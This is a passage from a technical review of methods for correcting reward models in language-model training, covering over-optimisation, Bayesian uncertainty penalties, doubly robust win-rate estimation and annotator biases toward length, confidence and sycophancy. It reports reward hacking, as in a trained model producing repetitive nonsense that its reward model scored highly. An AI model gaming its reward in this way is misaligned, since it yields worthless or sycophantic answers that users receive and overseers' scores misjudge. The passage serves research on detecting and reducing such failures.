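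None of the 30 published studies of reward model corrections in the review measured enough to establish that the correction worked. The review recommends using the corrected reward model to train at least two language models or select among their answers, then checking the answers' accuracy, length, confidence and sycophancy. These features are connected. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter, after adjustment for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy, though sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

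### Over-optimisation and uncertain scores

Searching hard for high-scoring answers finds a reward model's mistakes even when we don't know which biases to look for. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is repetitive nonsense that the reward model scores above every sensible answer. If we sample 10 answers and keep the highest-scoring one, it is nonsense 1% of the time. With 1,000 answers, this rises to 63%. As we sample more answers, the average score of the one we keep continues to rise while its true quality falls. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

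*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes a real example. After long training, a language model answered a question about a generous company with many variations on "ensure quality and quality". The reward model scored this answer 7.1, while a larger "gold" reward model, which stood in for human judgement, scored it −0.9.

Their remedy is to estimate a range of plausible scores. They begin with the trained reward model and use the curvature of its loss to work out how far its weights could move and still fit the comparisons well. This approximates the posterior for the weights by a normal distribution, which gives each answer a mean score r and a variance Λ. The variance should be larger for answers unlike those in the training data. They then rank answers by

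r − k√Λ or r − kΛ,

where k sets the size of the penalty. With the first formula and k = 1, a familiar answer with a score of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets 4.5. A strange answer with a score of 7 and a standard deviation of 3 gets 4, so the familiar one wins.

Yang and colleagues tested this with 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. As they selected from more answers by the ordinary score, the gold score eventually fell. The penalty considerably reduced this problem. Averaging several reward models also helped, and combining the average with the penalty worked better still. The reward model they corrected had only 70 million parameters, and the gold model was an imperfect substitute for people.

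The penalty does not follow from Bayes' rule. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) shows that if exp(r/β) is the likelihood, as in the account of Korbak and colleagues, averaging it over the uncertainty in r raises the effective reward. If r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², the effective reward is μ + σ²/(2β). With β = 1, the strange answer would get 11.5 and the familiar one 5.1. Averaging the scores themselves would give 7 and 5, with neither a bonus nor a penalty for uncertainty.

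A developer who subtracts a penalty is therefore adding a cautious decision rule. This is sensible here because Yang and colleagues centre each range on the ordinary score, no matter how unfamiliar the answer is. A hierarchical model would instead pull a poorly supported score towards the average, which would reduce the need for a penalty.

Later methods use more kinds of uncertainty. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward when the models in an ensemble disagree or when annotators disagree. But annotators may disagree because they want different things, and discounting the reward in those cases would weaken training on the questions that divide people. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that infers its posterior from a few examples, so a user can change what it rewards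 without retraining it.

### Protection against a wrong statistical model

The Bradley–Terry model can itself be wrong. Frauen and colleagues note that people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of scores can represent. They point to *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025), whose method estimates the probability that an annotator prefers the new model's answer to the original model's.

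Suppose there are two possible answers, A and B. The original model gives B 20% of the time and the new model gives it 60% of the time. Annotators prefer B to A in 70% of comparisons. The new model's true win rate is then 58%, if identical answers count as half a win.

One way to estimate this is to predict people's choices with a preference model. If the preference model wrongly predicts a 50-50 split between A and B, the estimate is 50%. Xu and colleagues add a correction based on the recorded comparisons between the original model's answers. Each answer gets a weight, its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the original one, which is 3 for B and 0.5 for A. When a pair contains one of each, the correction is

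½ × (3 − 0.5) × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.25

on average. Such pairs make up 32% of the data, so the correction adds 8 points and gives the right answer, 58%.

| Preference model | Assumed share of B from the original model | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Right (70%) | Right (20%) | 58% |
| Wrong (50%) | Right (20%) | 58% |
| Right (70%) | Wrong (50%) | 58% |
| Wrong (50%) | Wrong (50%) | 51% |

If the preference model is correct, its errors average to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. Statisticians call this kind of estimator doubly robust because only one of the two, the model or the weights, has to be correct. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (2024) applies this principle to language models, and Xu and colleagues extend it to comparisons between two answers.

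In a test on film reviews where the true answer was known, Xu and colleagues' estimator had a large error only when both of its parts were wrong, and more data then barely reduced the error. For training, they maximise the estimated win rate with the usual KL penalty. On summaries, GPT-4o preferred the trained model's output to that of seven variants of a standard method in 57.5% to 98.5% of comparisons. On dialogue, the version that used Bradley–Terry beat PPO 57% of the time but only matched the standard method. The weights can become very large for long answers, so they are capped, which can bring back some bias.

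Double robustness protects against a wrong model of people's choices, but it doesn't correct biases in the choices themselves. If annotators favour long answers for their length, the method will accurately estimate a win rate that is higher for longer answers.

Frauen and colleagues also cite work by Xia and colleagues that uses instrumental variables to remove confounding. An instrument changes the suspected cause but has no other connection with the outcome. For example, a developer could impose a stricter word limit on a random half of the answers. If the limit shortens answers by 100 words on average and makes annotators choose them 3 percentage points less often, the estimated effect of 100 extra words is 3 percentage points. This works only if the limit affects preferences through length alone. The experiment by Lamparth and colleagues gives reason to doubt this, because a word limit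 may also remove expressions of uncertainty.

### Errors that every annotator shares

If all annotators overrate confident answers, hiring more of them would not correct the bias, just as judging more examples does not correct a biased automated judge. Reward models trained on those preferences would agree with one another, so an uncertainty penalty would not help. Yang and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the members of an ensemble can all be over-optimised at once.

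RATE could show that confidence raises a response's score, but not whether confidence should affect the score. Crome relies on a language model to list the qualities that should affect the score, and that model may have learned the same mistake from similar annotators.

The hypotheses "confidence makes answers better" and "annotators overrate confidence" can predict exactly the same choices, so the comparisons alone cannot identify true quality.

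Evidence from outside the comparisons can separate the two hypotheses. On factual questions, a developer could give the correct answers to a random half of the annotators. Suppose the annotators with the correct answers choose the more confident of two responses 50% of the time, and the other annotators choose it 70% of the time. The lack of information then accounts for the 20-point difference, and the developer could correct the reward model on such questions.

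The remedy is less clear for advice on a divorce or a career, where there are no correct answers to hand out. The developer could assume that annotators overrate confidence as much there as on factual questions, or calculate how the choice of answers would change under a range of assumptions. Frauen and colleagues suggest keeping a set of reward functions that fit the evidence. A developer could then avoid answers that score well only if annotators are right to prefer confidence.
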